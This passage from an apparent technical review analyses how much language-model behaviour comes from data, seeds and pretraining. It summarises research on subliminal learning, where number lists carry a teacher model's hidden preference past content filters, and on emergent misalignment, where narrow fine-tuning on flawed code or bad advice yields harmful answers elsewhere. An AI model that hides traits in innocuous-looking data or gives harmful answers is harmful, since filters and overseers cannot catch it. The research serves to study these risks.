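| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33 billion | 29 | 26 |

All eight ratios show a larger effect from the data than from the seed, but three of the four selection rules were designed to change these scores. If we keep only random selection and DSIR, the ratio for the smaller DCLM models on the targeted tests falls from 19 to 1.3.

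The influence of the corpus depends on the test, so a single number for it would hide the difference. With random selection, the smaller models scored 58.85 per cent on the targeted tests after training on DCLM and 59.12 per cent after FineWeb-Edu. This gap is smaller than the seeds alone would typically produce, so the estimated variance between the corpora is negative. On the other four tests, the same models scored 46.57 per cent after DCLM and 42.60 per cent after FineWeb-Edu, and the ratio is about 11.

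The near-tie on the targeted tests is an average of larger differences. Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on three corpora. ARC-Easy accuracy was 74 per cent with FineWeb-Edu, 70 per cent with DCLM and 61 per cent with C4, an older web corpus. The ranking reversed on HellaSwag, with C4 at 49 per cent and FineWeb-Edu at 47. Word frequencies correctly predicted the ranking of the three corpora on all nine tests in this comparison, but they did not predict scores on grammar or arithmetic, where word order matters more.

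For a developer choosing data, the size of the effect is more useful than the share. Kim and colleagues trained models on the best-matching 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of DCLM and on all of it. Accuracy on the targeted tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of mismatch that selection removed on DCLM, and by about 8 points per bit on FineWeb-Edu. The strongest filter removed only about 0.25 bits on DCLM, so the gain on the targeted tests there was 3.6 points. The average on the other four tests changed by less than a point.

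Redrawing the data had a much smaller effect. In an experiment with models of 400 million parameters, Kim and colleagues trained on five random samples from each of three corpora, and samples from the same corpus gave similar accuracies. With the larger models, they also repeated the random part of the selection rules with different seeds. The standard deviation for DSIR on the targeted tests was at most 0.56 points, about as large as the variation from the training seed. These two sources of variation may partly overlap. The random selection from DCLM contained 155 billion tokens and each model trained on only 70 billion of them, so if the training seed also controls the sampling, changing it also partly redraws the data.

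### Behaviour that hardly varies between data sets

In all these experiments, the corpora led to different scores. But training data can also shape behaviour in nearly the same way whichever ordinary corpus is used, which leaves little variance to divide between data and seed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) gives an example from how language models develop during pretraining.

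Michaelov and colleagues compared models' predictions with those of much simpler methods. A unigram method predicts each word from its overall frequency, a bigram method also uses the word before it, and so on up to five-word sequences. Early in training, the models' predictions were closest to word frequencies. They then moved away from the frequencies and towards the bigram predictions, and later towards predictions based on longer sequences. These phases appeared in more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two English data sets, OpenWebText and The Pile. The models had three quite different architectures: the Transformer, Mamba and RWKV.

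Any estimate of the share of variance in these phases that comes from the data would be unstable, because the timing differs so little between runs that a single odd checkpoint could change the split. But the phases clearly depend on the data. Michaelov and colleagues calculated the simple predictions from the same corpus that each model had learned from, and a model trained on random strings of words would have no useful word sequences to learn. The runs agree because both corpora are large collections of English, in which frequencies are easy to learn and longer patterns are rarer. As with the thousand models that all answer in English, a developer can't infer from a low data share what very different data would do.

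Michaelov and colleagues also report that word frequency, word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context together explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in a model's predictions. This is variance between words within one model, so the remaining 2 per cent doesn't measure the effect of the seed. The figure is high mostly because every model assigns "the" a far higher probability than "thermostat".

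The same caution applies to the agreement between models. Michaelov and colleagues trained six seeds of each of the three architectures, using the same text in the same order across architectures. From training step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave to the test words were correlated at 0.93 or higher. Two models can agree this well over thousands of words and still choose different answers to a close question, as the PolyPythias did on more than a third of the science questions. A trait such as refusing borderline requests depends on close choices, so it can vary a great deal between seeds even if the models' general development hardly varies.

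### Why one run cannot show what one example did

Training-data attribution means trying to trace a model's output back to particular training examples. The most direct test is to remove the examples, retrain the model and see what changes. This works well for a whole corpus, whose effect can be several times that of the seed, but the effect of a single example is usually far smaller than the variation between runs.

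Suppose that removing one conversation lowers the average refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, and that the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points. Training once with the conversation and once without it gives a difference with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the result is almost as likely to go up as down. To detect an average effect *τ* against seed noise *σ*, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of success, the number of runs needed on each side is about

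15.7 × (*σ*/*τ*)²

Here *σ*/*τ* is 30, so the experiment needs about 14,000 runs with the conversation and 14,000 without it.

Using the same seeds for both datasets reduces the noise in the comparison only if runs that share a seed have positively correlated scores. If *ρ* is that correlation and *σ*² is the variance of each run's score, the variance of their difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). In a sensitive deep network, removing an example makes the two runs diverge, just as changing one weight does, and *ρ* can fall close to zero. The two scores then differ widely, for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned from the example. A single example can therefore have a large total effect on a run but a tiny main effect, which is its average effect across seeds.

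Testing many examples at once can save training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random subsets of a training set, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset. Each run includes some examples and leaves out others, so it provides evidence about all of them. The method still needed hundreds of thousands of small classifiers, which rules it out for large language models.

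Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating its result from the final model. For a training set of *n* examples, removing example *z* changes an output *f* by approximately

(1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*(*z*)

Here ∇*ℓ*(*z*) is the direction in weight space that most increases the loss on the example, ∇*f* is the direction that most increases the output, and *H* describes how the total loss curves around the final weights. An example has a large influence if unlearning it would move the weights in a direction that changes the output substantially. The usual derivation assumes that training ends at a single lowest point and that removing the example shifts this point slightly. Deep networks have many possible end points, so retraining may finish at a very different one. A poor match between the formula and one retrained model could therefore come from a bad estimate or from retraining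 noise.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated the effect of a training example as having a distribution over training runs. They found that noise from the initialisation and the composition of batches was often larger than the influence of individual examples. They also found that few pairs of training example and test case showed a consistent influence across runs, and concluded that attribution is reliable only for those pairs.

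In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how changing the data would alter the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, which can reveal effects that an average misses. Suppose that every run refuses 20 per cent of requests when a certain example is left out of the data, but that when it is included, half of the runs refuse 10 per cent and half refuse 30 per cent. The example has no effect on the average, but it creates all the variation between seeds. They also showed that influence functions can be derived in this setting without assuming that the training loss has a single lowest point, by following the effect of a small change in the data through all the steps of training. This may explain why influence functions are sometimes useful in deep networks even though their original assumptions fail. The estimate then describes a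 tendency over many possible runs, so a developer who has only one model still cannot be sure that the example made that model behave as it does.

### Data that work from only one starting point

In the experiments above, the effects of a corpus were fairly consistent across seeds, but in subliminal learning a data set has a large effect on models from one starting point and little or none on others. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed the language model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls. They asked this "teacher" to continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Numbers from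 a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

The numbers had much less effect on other models. Students based on Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer, did not pick up the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano teacher. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did transmit preferences to each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a shared initialisation. If the lists had contained a message about owls that any reader could decode, we would expect other capable models to learn from it too.

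"Starting point" here means the weights at the beginning of fine-tuning, which already contain everything from pretraining. To test the role of random starting weights directly, Cloud and colleagues used small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each had ten outputs, one for each digit, and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs changed too because they share the network's inner layers. The student then learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit or a label in training, it classified more than half of the test digits correctly if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher. A student with different starting weights did not learn to classify them.

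In a crossed design, this effect is almost entirely an interaction between the data and the initialisation. Suppose we make teachers from initialisations A and B, and train students from A and B on the outputs of each teacher. Suppose also, in round numbers, that students reach 50 per cent accuracy when they share their teacher's initialisation and stay at chance, 10 per cent, when they don't. Each set of outputs then gives an average accuracy of 30 per cent, as does each student initialisation, so the main effects of the data and of the initialisation are both zero. The interaction accounts for all of the variance, which is 400 squared percentage points.

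Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared start matters. The case of squared error shows the idea. Let both networks start from weights *θ*, and let the teacher take one small step *εg*, where *g* is the direction that reduces its own loss fastest. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *εJg*, where *J* is the table of how much each output responds to each weight. The student still has the old outputs. A training step that brings them closer to the teacher's moves its weights in the direction

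*J*ᵀ*Jg*

To see whether this direction agrees with the teacher's, take the product of the two:

*g* · *J*ᵀ*Jg* = ‖*Jg*‖²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student never moves against the teacher's step. Unless the product is zero, a small enough student step also reduces the teacher's loss. The argument doesn't require the inputs to be related to the teacher's task, so they can be noise or lists of numbers.

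If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different *J*, and most of the gap between their outputs comes from the difference in starting weights. The product is no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative.

The theorem assumes identical starting weights, a single small step by each network and a student that copies the teacher's outputs exactly as computed. The owl experiment used many steps and sampled text, which contains only the numbers the teacher picked. The theorem therefore makes the result less surprising, but it does not predict the size of the effect or guarantee that a preference will transfer in any particular case. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the transfer depended mostly on a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently.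 Leaving those tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

When a developer fine-tunes a model on text written by another model, the effect depends on how the two models are related as well as on the content of the text. Testing the data on an unrelated model could miss a problem, so the test has to use the model the developer plans to train.

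*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a shared starting point is not always necessary. The researchers selected examples from ordinary preference data, which record which of two answers people liked better. Models trained on the selected examples acquired specific preferences or replied in a language that did not appear in those examples, and the effects persisted across models with different architectures. This may work with ordinary text because models trained on similar corpora learn similar associations between words, whereas lists of numbers offer few such associations. The selected data have a main effect, so switching to an unrelated model would not reliably remove it.

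## How to divide behaviour between pretraining, fine-tuning data and seeds

Most people who train a language model start from pretrained weights rather than random ones, and the subliminal-learning experiments show that those weights can determine whether a data set has any effect. A fine-tuned model's behaviour therefore has at least three sources: the pretrained model, the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuning seed.

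### An affordable crossed design

The experimenter fine-tunes each of several pretrained models on each of several data sets and repeats every combination with several seeds. With four models, four data sets and five seeds, this takes 80 fine-tuning runs and no pretraining. The earlier formulas for a crossed design apply, with the pretrained model in place of the corpus, the fine-tuning set in place of the initialisation, and the seeds as replicates. They give the main effects of the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data, the interaction between them, and the remaining variance between seeds.

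The main weakness is that two pretrained models usually differ in much more than their training data. They also differ in architecture, size, vocabulary and length of training. Most were pretrained with only one seed, so the difference between two models also includes the effect of their seeds. The main effect of the pretrained model combines all these differences, so a large one does not show that the pretraining data caused it.

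In a few public collections, models of the same size differ only in pretraining data, seed or both. DataDecide varies both the data and the seed, and PolyPythias varies only the seed. Fine-tuning every model on each of several datasets would separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the pretraining seed, though only for models of up to about a billion parameters.

### Thirty-two cognitive biases in twelve models

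Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to ask where language models get cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, which pair requests with suitable answers. Tulu-2, the set that OLMo's developers had used, contains conversations. Flan, the set used to make the fine-tuned version of T5, combines more than 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each set with three seeds, which gave 12 models, and they call this swapping of instruction sets between models cross-tuning. To save computing time, they used LoRA, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

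They tested each model for 32 biases. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model plays a manager who must decide what percentage of some equipment to allocate to a project. One version of the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score compares the answers with and without this irrelevant number. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as the human one.

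Individual scores varied a great deal between seeds. On status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so two showed the reverse of the human bias and one showed the bias itself. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between these three models averages about 0.10, nearly as large as the average size of a bias, ignoring its sign, which is about 0.11. By contrast, their accuracy on the MMLU exam questions differed by no more than a percentage point. Averaging the three seeds recovered part of a stable pattern. The averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

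To compare the two factors, Itzhak and colleagues treated a model's 32 scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then asked whether the points group more neatly by pretrained model or by instruction data. One of their measures is the silhouette. For each model, let *a* be the average distance to the other models in its group and *b* the average distance to the models in the other group. The silhouette is the average over all models of

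(*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*)

It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when the grouping makes no difference. Another measure, the Calinski–Harabasz index, divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, adjusting for the number of groups and models.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz index |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 2.753 |
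| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.651 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.069 |
| Best two groups found by an algorithm | 0.104 | 2.530 |

Grouping by pretrained model did as well as K-means, an algorithm that finds two groups without using labels. This grouping was statistically significant, while grouping by instruction data was not. When Itzhak and colleagues used a separate score for each of 6,000 test scenarios, both groupings became significant, with silhouette scores of 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for instruction data.

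They repeated the analysis on six models fine-tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of shared conversations. Grouping the models by pretrained model again worked better than grouping them by fine-tuning data. Llama2 and Mistral have more similar architectures than OLMo and T5, so architecture is a less likely explanation for this result. However, other teams had fine-tuned the six models, and they had done so in different ways.

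Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning only modifies them. They acknowledge that their controlled experiment had only two base models, with different architectures, and two instruction sets, and that it relied on LoRA and a reduced version of Flan. Pretraining is confounded with fine-tuning settings as well as architecture, because each model kept its own settings. OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps and T5 for about 16,000, so a bias that depends on the length of fine-tuning would look as if it came from pretraining.

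### Why cluster quality is not a share of variance

The silhouette uses plain distances, not squared ones, so the values for different factors are not parts of a total, and a silhouette of 0.104 does not mean that the pretrained model accounts for 10.4 per cent of the variance. If noise were spread evenly over many biases, a factor that accounted for half the variance would have a silhouette of only about 0.42. The silhouettes also have no term for the seed. They can show that one grouping fits better than the other, but not how much of the variation both leave unexplained.

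The Calinski–Harabasz index, *C*, is easier to convert. For two groups and *n* models, the fraction of the variation that lies between the groups is

*C*/(*C* + *n* − 2)

With 12 models, this gives 22 per cent for the pretrained model, 14 for the instruction data and 10 for random labels. If the calculation also included the developers' two original models, the figures are 19, 12 and 8 per cent.

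Itzhak and colleagues published the score of every seed on every bias, so we can calculate a full split. We derived the shares below from their rounded scores; the paper does not report them. We summed the squared deviations over all 32 biases, so biases with widely scattered scores count for more.

| Source | Share of the variation | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20% | 12% |
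| Instruction data | 13% | 6% |
| Interaction of the two | 11% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 56% | 78% |

The right-hand column subtracts the share that each factor would explain by chance if its labels had no effect, which here is 1/11, or 9 per cent. It also treats the two models and two data sets as the only ones of interest.

The pretrained model has about twice the effect of the instruction data, which agrees with the ranking by Itzhak and colleagues. But both effects are small compared with the differences between seeds, which include any measurement noise. The pretrained model can be the best predictor of a model's overall pattern of biases and still be a poor predictor of any one bias in the next run.

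The split also depends on which bias is measured. For the framing effect, where the wording of a choice changes the answer, the pretrained model accounts for 71 per cent of the uncorrected variation, because the OLMo models were far more susceptible whichever instruction data they were fine-tuned on. For loss aversion, the instruction data account for 68 per cent, because Tulu-2 produced higher scores than Flan in both models.

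### The pretraining seed after fine-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues had only one copy of each pretrained model, so they could not measure the effect of the pretraining seed. Earlier work on BERT had mostly varied the fine-tuning seed. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues traced differences between fine-tuning runs to both the initial weights and the data order, and McCoy and colleagues showed that fine-tuned copies of BERT with similar test scores could generalise very differently. In a 2022 paper, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models pretrained from different seeds, and showed that the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning.

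Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this effect in an artificial world small enough for hundreds of pretraining runs. The world consists of 5,175 cities, each with a pair of coordinates. The training data omits the coordinates and gives seven kinds of geometric fact about the cities, such as the distance between city 6400 and city 8995, from which the model has to work out a map. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small Transformers, changing only the initialisation and the data order.

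They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join two cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalisation test mixed cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Random answers would score 6 per cent, and always giving the most common angle would score 10 per cent. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising only if its accuracy exceeded 20.5 per cent at some point during fine-tuning.

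The final pretraining losses of the 278 models were within 5 per cent of one another, but their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 models generalised at all, and 15 of them reached 0.30. Models with lower pretraining losses tended to be slightly more accurate (correlation −0.41), but only two of the 27 models with the lowest losses reached 0.30. Accuracy on questions like those in fine-tuning was also a poor guide to accuracy on mixed questions, since the median model got 89 per cent of the fine-tuning-like questions right.

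Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss. Accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and it correlated at 0.84 with the result from the end of pretraining. The differences between seeds were therefore largely in place before pretraining finished, even among models with the same loss.

### Neither initialisation nor data order alone

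To find out which part of the seed was responsible, Yang and Park took ten of the seeds and trained a model with every combination of their initialisations and data orders, 100 models in all. If some initialisations were good in themselves, those from successful runs should also have done well with other data orders. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its initialisation with the other nine data orders was −0.12. The correlation between the original score and the average score of the seed's data order with the other nine initialisations was 0.02.

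The initialisation from the best original run averaged only 0.15 when paired with other data orders, and that run's data order averaged 0.18 with other initialisations. The best new combination scored 0.36, while the two runs that supplied its parts had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

This looks like the interaction between initialisation and data order that appeared in image classifiers and image generators. But each combination was run only once, so some of it may be hardware noise, which a same-seed control would measure. The two correlations are also imprecise because each uses only ten seeds, and both are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. The grid is good evidence that neither part guarantees success, but weaker evidence that neither has any main effect.

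### Two shares for the same effect

Yang and Park compared the pretraining seed with the fine-tuning seed twice. They first chose seven pretrained models that spanned the range of outcomes and fine-tuned each with 14 data orders. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 per cent of the variance. When they then drew 43 pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each with ten data orders, its share was 73.6 per cent.

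Both figures are intraclass correlations, the fraction of variance between groups, where a group is all the fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model. Let V_P be the variance between pretrained models, V_F the variance between fine-tuning seeds, and *n* the number of fine-tuning runs per model. The analysis of variance calculates two averages of squared deviations. The one within groups estimates V_F, and the one between groups estimates V_F + *n*V_P. Their ratio, *F*, therefore estimates 1 + *n*V_P/V_F, and rearranging gives

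V_P/(V_P + V_F) = (*F* − 1)/(*F* − 1 + *n*)

This reproduces both of the published shares:

- For the seven chosen models, *F* = 125 and *n* = 14, so the share is 124/138, or 89.9 per cent.
- For the 43 random models, *F* = 29 and *n* = 10, so the share is 28/38, or 73.7 per cent. The less rounded value of *F*, 28.9, gives 73.6.

Choosing extreme seeds raises the share because it increases the variance between groups. The median scores of the seven chosen models have a standard deviation of about 0.127, compared with 0.036 for the 43 random ones. This alone would have raised the share to about 97 per cent. But three of the seven were borderline models, whose results depended heavily on the fine-tuning seed. Such models make up only 17 per cent of the full set, so including three of them also raised V_F, which kept the share to 90 per cent.

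The figure from the random sample is the better guide to a new pretraining run. Its 95 per cent interval is about 65 to 82 per cent assuming normal distributions, but that assumption is doubtful here because a few seeds do far better than the rest. Most of the 43 models probably did not generalise, since 78 per cent of the full set did not, so the figure largely reflects differences between models that failed to generalise.

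Neither percentage says anything about the data, which were the same in every run.

### What the pretraining seed changes

Yang and Park suspected that the seed affects fine-tuning through the model's representations, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each piece of text. In a good model, the representations of the cities might form one accurate map, while in a poor one the Americas and the rest of the world might not fit together on one map.

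To test whether a correct map would be enough, they first ran a separate version of the experiment in which they added each city's true coordinates to the model's internal calculations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. It stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so the gain came from the correct geometry, not the extra input.

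They then tried to transfer a representation from a successful model, the teacher, to a poor one. If *h*(*x*) is the output of the model's fifth layer on text *x*, and *h**(*x*) is the teacher's, they added this penalty to the training loss:

‖*h*(*x*) − *h**(*x*)‖²

They applied it first during further training on ordinary pretraining text, and then throughout fine-tuning. Two poor models that had scored 0.10 and 0.07 without it scored 0.28 and 0.27 with it. Training the same models to imitate the teacher's predictions instead of its fifth layer made their predictions more like the teacher's, but both scored only 0.07. So two models can make mostly the same predictions before fine-tuning and still respond to it differently.

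Yang and Park also used 274 of the models in turn as the teacher for one poor model. The poor model's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the accuracy each teacher reached in a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to its representations. But in a smaller test with 29 teachers, the poor model's gains had no such relation to the teachers' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (the correlation was −0.21). The experiments show that representations can cause better generalisation, but they do not identify the property that makes a representation good. None of the simple geometric measures that Yang and Park tried reliably predicted which models would be best.

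In another experiment, Yang and Park changed the data by pretraining models on statements that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised, and supplying the missing statements after pretraining did not help in any of 25 runs. Yang and Park calculate that the true success rate for the 30 runs is below 10 per cent, but this treats the runs as independent, although 25 of them came from five pretrained models. If 22 per cent of seeds could succeed, as with the mixed data, there would be a 28 per cent chance of all five models failing. A stronger reason to expect failure is that the training statements contained almost no information about how the two halves of the map fit together.

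### The test on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the transfer on real language models, the PolyPythias with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on sentences that say which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 people, the training text also included a question about which country they live in. They then tested the models with this question about the other 160 people, so the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately.

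With one fine-tuning run per pretraining seed, accuracy across the ten seeds ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 in the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 in the larger ones. These ranges include variation from the fine-tuning seed, so they don't measure how much of the spread is due to pretraining.

Transferring a representation from a stronger seed raised the weakest small model's score from 0.222 to 0.403. Part of the gain could have come from restraining the model's internal changes, so as a control, Yang and Park also held the model close to its own pretrained representation, which gave 0.256. In the larger models, the transfer beat this control in 22 of 24 settings that used deep layers. It added little or nothing in earlier layers, and a preliminary attempt with earlier layers and a stronger penalty had failed. The Pythia results support the claim that models pretrained from different seeds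 have different representations and that these differences affect fine-tuning, but they do not show that the effect is as large as in the artificial world.

### What drives emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on computer code with security flaws, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. The cause could be the meaning of the training data, surface features such as answer length, or the starting model. Three studies from 2026 provide some evidence on each, but none repeatedly tests every combination of these factors, which is necessary to estimate how much of the variance each explains.

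Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow data sets, including insecure code and incorrect advice on medicine, finance and cars. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions from outside the subject of the training data. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, their measure of the change is

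(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, gives 0.5, because it covers half of the distance to 100 per cent.

The starting model made a large difference. Averaged over the data sets, the change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. But these differences again reflect several factors combined. LoRA altered the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, which may have limited how much the model could change. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes.

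Domingues and colleagues trained each of the 104 combinations with a single seed, so their results can't separate an interaction between model and data from the effect of the seed. Their narrow confidence intervals account only for the choice of test questions. The differences between seeds in the bias scores are a reason not to read too much into any one combination.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for the influence of the starting model. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variance. This is variance between questions within a model, not between training runs, but it suggests that the starting model influences which questions will bring out the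 misbehaviour. The starting model is not the only influence, because fine-tuning one model on different narrow data sets did not always produce the same pattern.

Two comparisons also provide good evidence that the content of the answers matters. For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. Misbehaviour hardly increased in these copies, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with answers written by people, training models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each chemistry question from an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, so something besides bad advice must have contributed, perhaps the style of the forum or a partial loss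 of the model's earlier safety training.

Datasets with matched prompts can still differ in the length or style of their answers, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that length can be misleading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The risky advice caused misalignment, and about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it. The model then stayed aligned when the risky advice returned, as if the safe examples had protected it.

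Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid cure largely disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again. Answer length had therefore affected how easily the misalignment went away and came back. The experiment used only one base model and does not show that length caused the misalignment in the first place.

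A crossed experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would write harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, each in a short and a long version, and fine-tune several starting models on each of the four sets. With four models and five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, this would take 80 runs. The main effect of harmfulness would measure the effect of meaning at equal length, and the interactions would show whether length matters only for harmful answers or only in some models. If some of the starting models differed only in their pretraining seed, the same runs would also show how much of a model's susceptibility is due to chance in pretraining.

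## How to treat the training environment in reinforcement learning

In all the comparisons so far, the training examples existed before the run began, so an experimenter could give the same ones to every model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its training data by acting. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, and the updated model then produces the next training data. A small early difference between two models therefore makes them act differently and learn from different data.

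### How early luck can persist

Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, illustrates this feedback. Suppose a model can solve a task in two equally good ways, and each success makes it more likely to use the same way again. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, which represent the two ways. Each draw takes a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws the fraction of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Across many urns that follow these same rules, the average is 50 per cent and the standard deviation is 29 percentage points.

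If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the standard deviation falls to 11 points, because each draw changes the odds much less. A pretrained model with strong tendencies might vary less between runs than a randomly initialised one for a similar reason, though real training algorithms are more complicated than an urn.

The starting weights also limit what a model can learn from a reward. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a model with 35 billion parameters that operates websites from screenshots. On one site it placed an order correctly and then kept clicking. It did not stop in any of the 15 recorded situations used to check this. Training with the reward alone left the stopping rate at zero for all three seeds, because there was no stopping action to reward. Training the model to imitate a separate model's decision to stop raised the rate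 to 100 per cent. The same reward might have worked on a model that already stopped occasionally.

### What an experimenter can set separately

| Input | How to vary it alone | What its effect still includes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Use a separate seed or another saved model | All later differences in experience |
| Tasks and their order | Give each run a different saved list | The effect of early successes on later attempts |
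| Environment randomness, such as starting positions | Tie each random number to a task and a step | The model's actions, which lead to different situations even with the same random numbers |
| Action sampling | Use a separate seed for the model's choices | The environment's responses to those choices |
| Rewards and rules for ending an attempt | Change one rule and keep the rest | Both the credit for an action and the situations that occur in training |

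Training two models on the same list of tasks doesn't guarantee that they learn from the same data. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples several answers to each task and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task in that round, so two models with the same list can learn from different tasks.

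As in other kinds of training, one seed often controls several of these inputs. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to find items on a screen, the seed determines which 8,000 training tasks are drawn from a larger collection, the order of those tasks and the sampling of answers. Every run starts from the same weights, so the "seed effect" reflects task content, task order and answer sampling, but not initialisation.

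### Replaying recorded experience

An experimenter can hold the data fixed while varying the initialisation by recording one model's attempts and training all the models on that recording. This measures how the starting weights affect what a model learns from given experience, but not how they affect which experience it would have collected. A full comparison therefore also needs runs in which each model collects its own experience.

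Replay also changes the training procedure. Many algorithms correct for the fact that another model chose the actions, by weighting them with the ratio

*π*ₙₑᵥᵥ(action)/*π*ᵣₑ꜀ₒᵣ𝒹ₑ𝒹(action)

where each *π* is the probability that a model gives to the action. If the new model gives each of 40 actions 0.8 times the recorded model's probability, the ratio for the whole sequence is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.0001. An algorithm that used this ratio would learn almost nothing from the recording.

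Sahu and Pandey come closest to a crossed experiment on a language-model agent. They recorded three separate batches of attempts by the original model and crossed them with eight training seeds, on each of three tasks. Squaring their published standard deviations gives these shares of variance:

| Correction to learn | Data batch | Training seed | Test situations | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
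| Stop after ordering | 16% | 8% | 23% | 53% |
| Click the right field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click a search filter | 48% | 10% | 7% | 34% |

They conclude that the training seed matters little, and they attribute the remaining variation to differences between runs that the seed does not control. But the design appears to have only one run for each combination of batch and seed, so the remaining variation also includes any interaction between batch and seed. On the hardest task, the seed could account for anywhere from 10 to about 45 per cent of the variation in total. Hardware noise probably explains some of the remaining variation, since one set-up succeeded in 5 per cent of test situations and, when retrained without changes, in 86 per cent.

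The data shares are uncertain too, because they come from only three batches. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsets of one batch instead of collecting separate batches, the standard deviation on the hardest task halved. The experiment also mixed rewards with imitation, and recording the attempts in advance removed the feedback that distinguishes reinforcement learning.

### The XLand-MiniGrid audit

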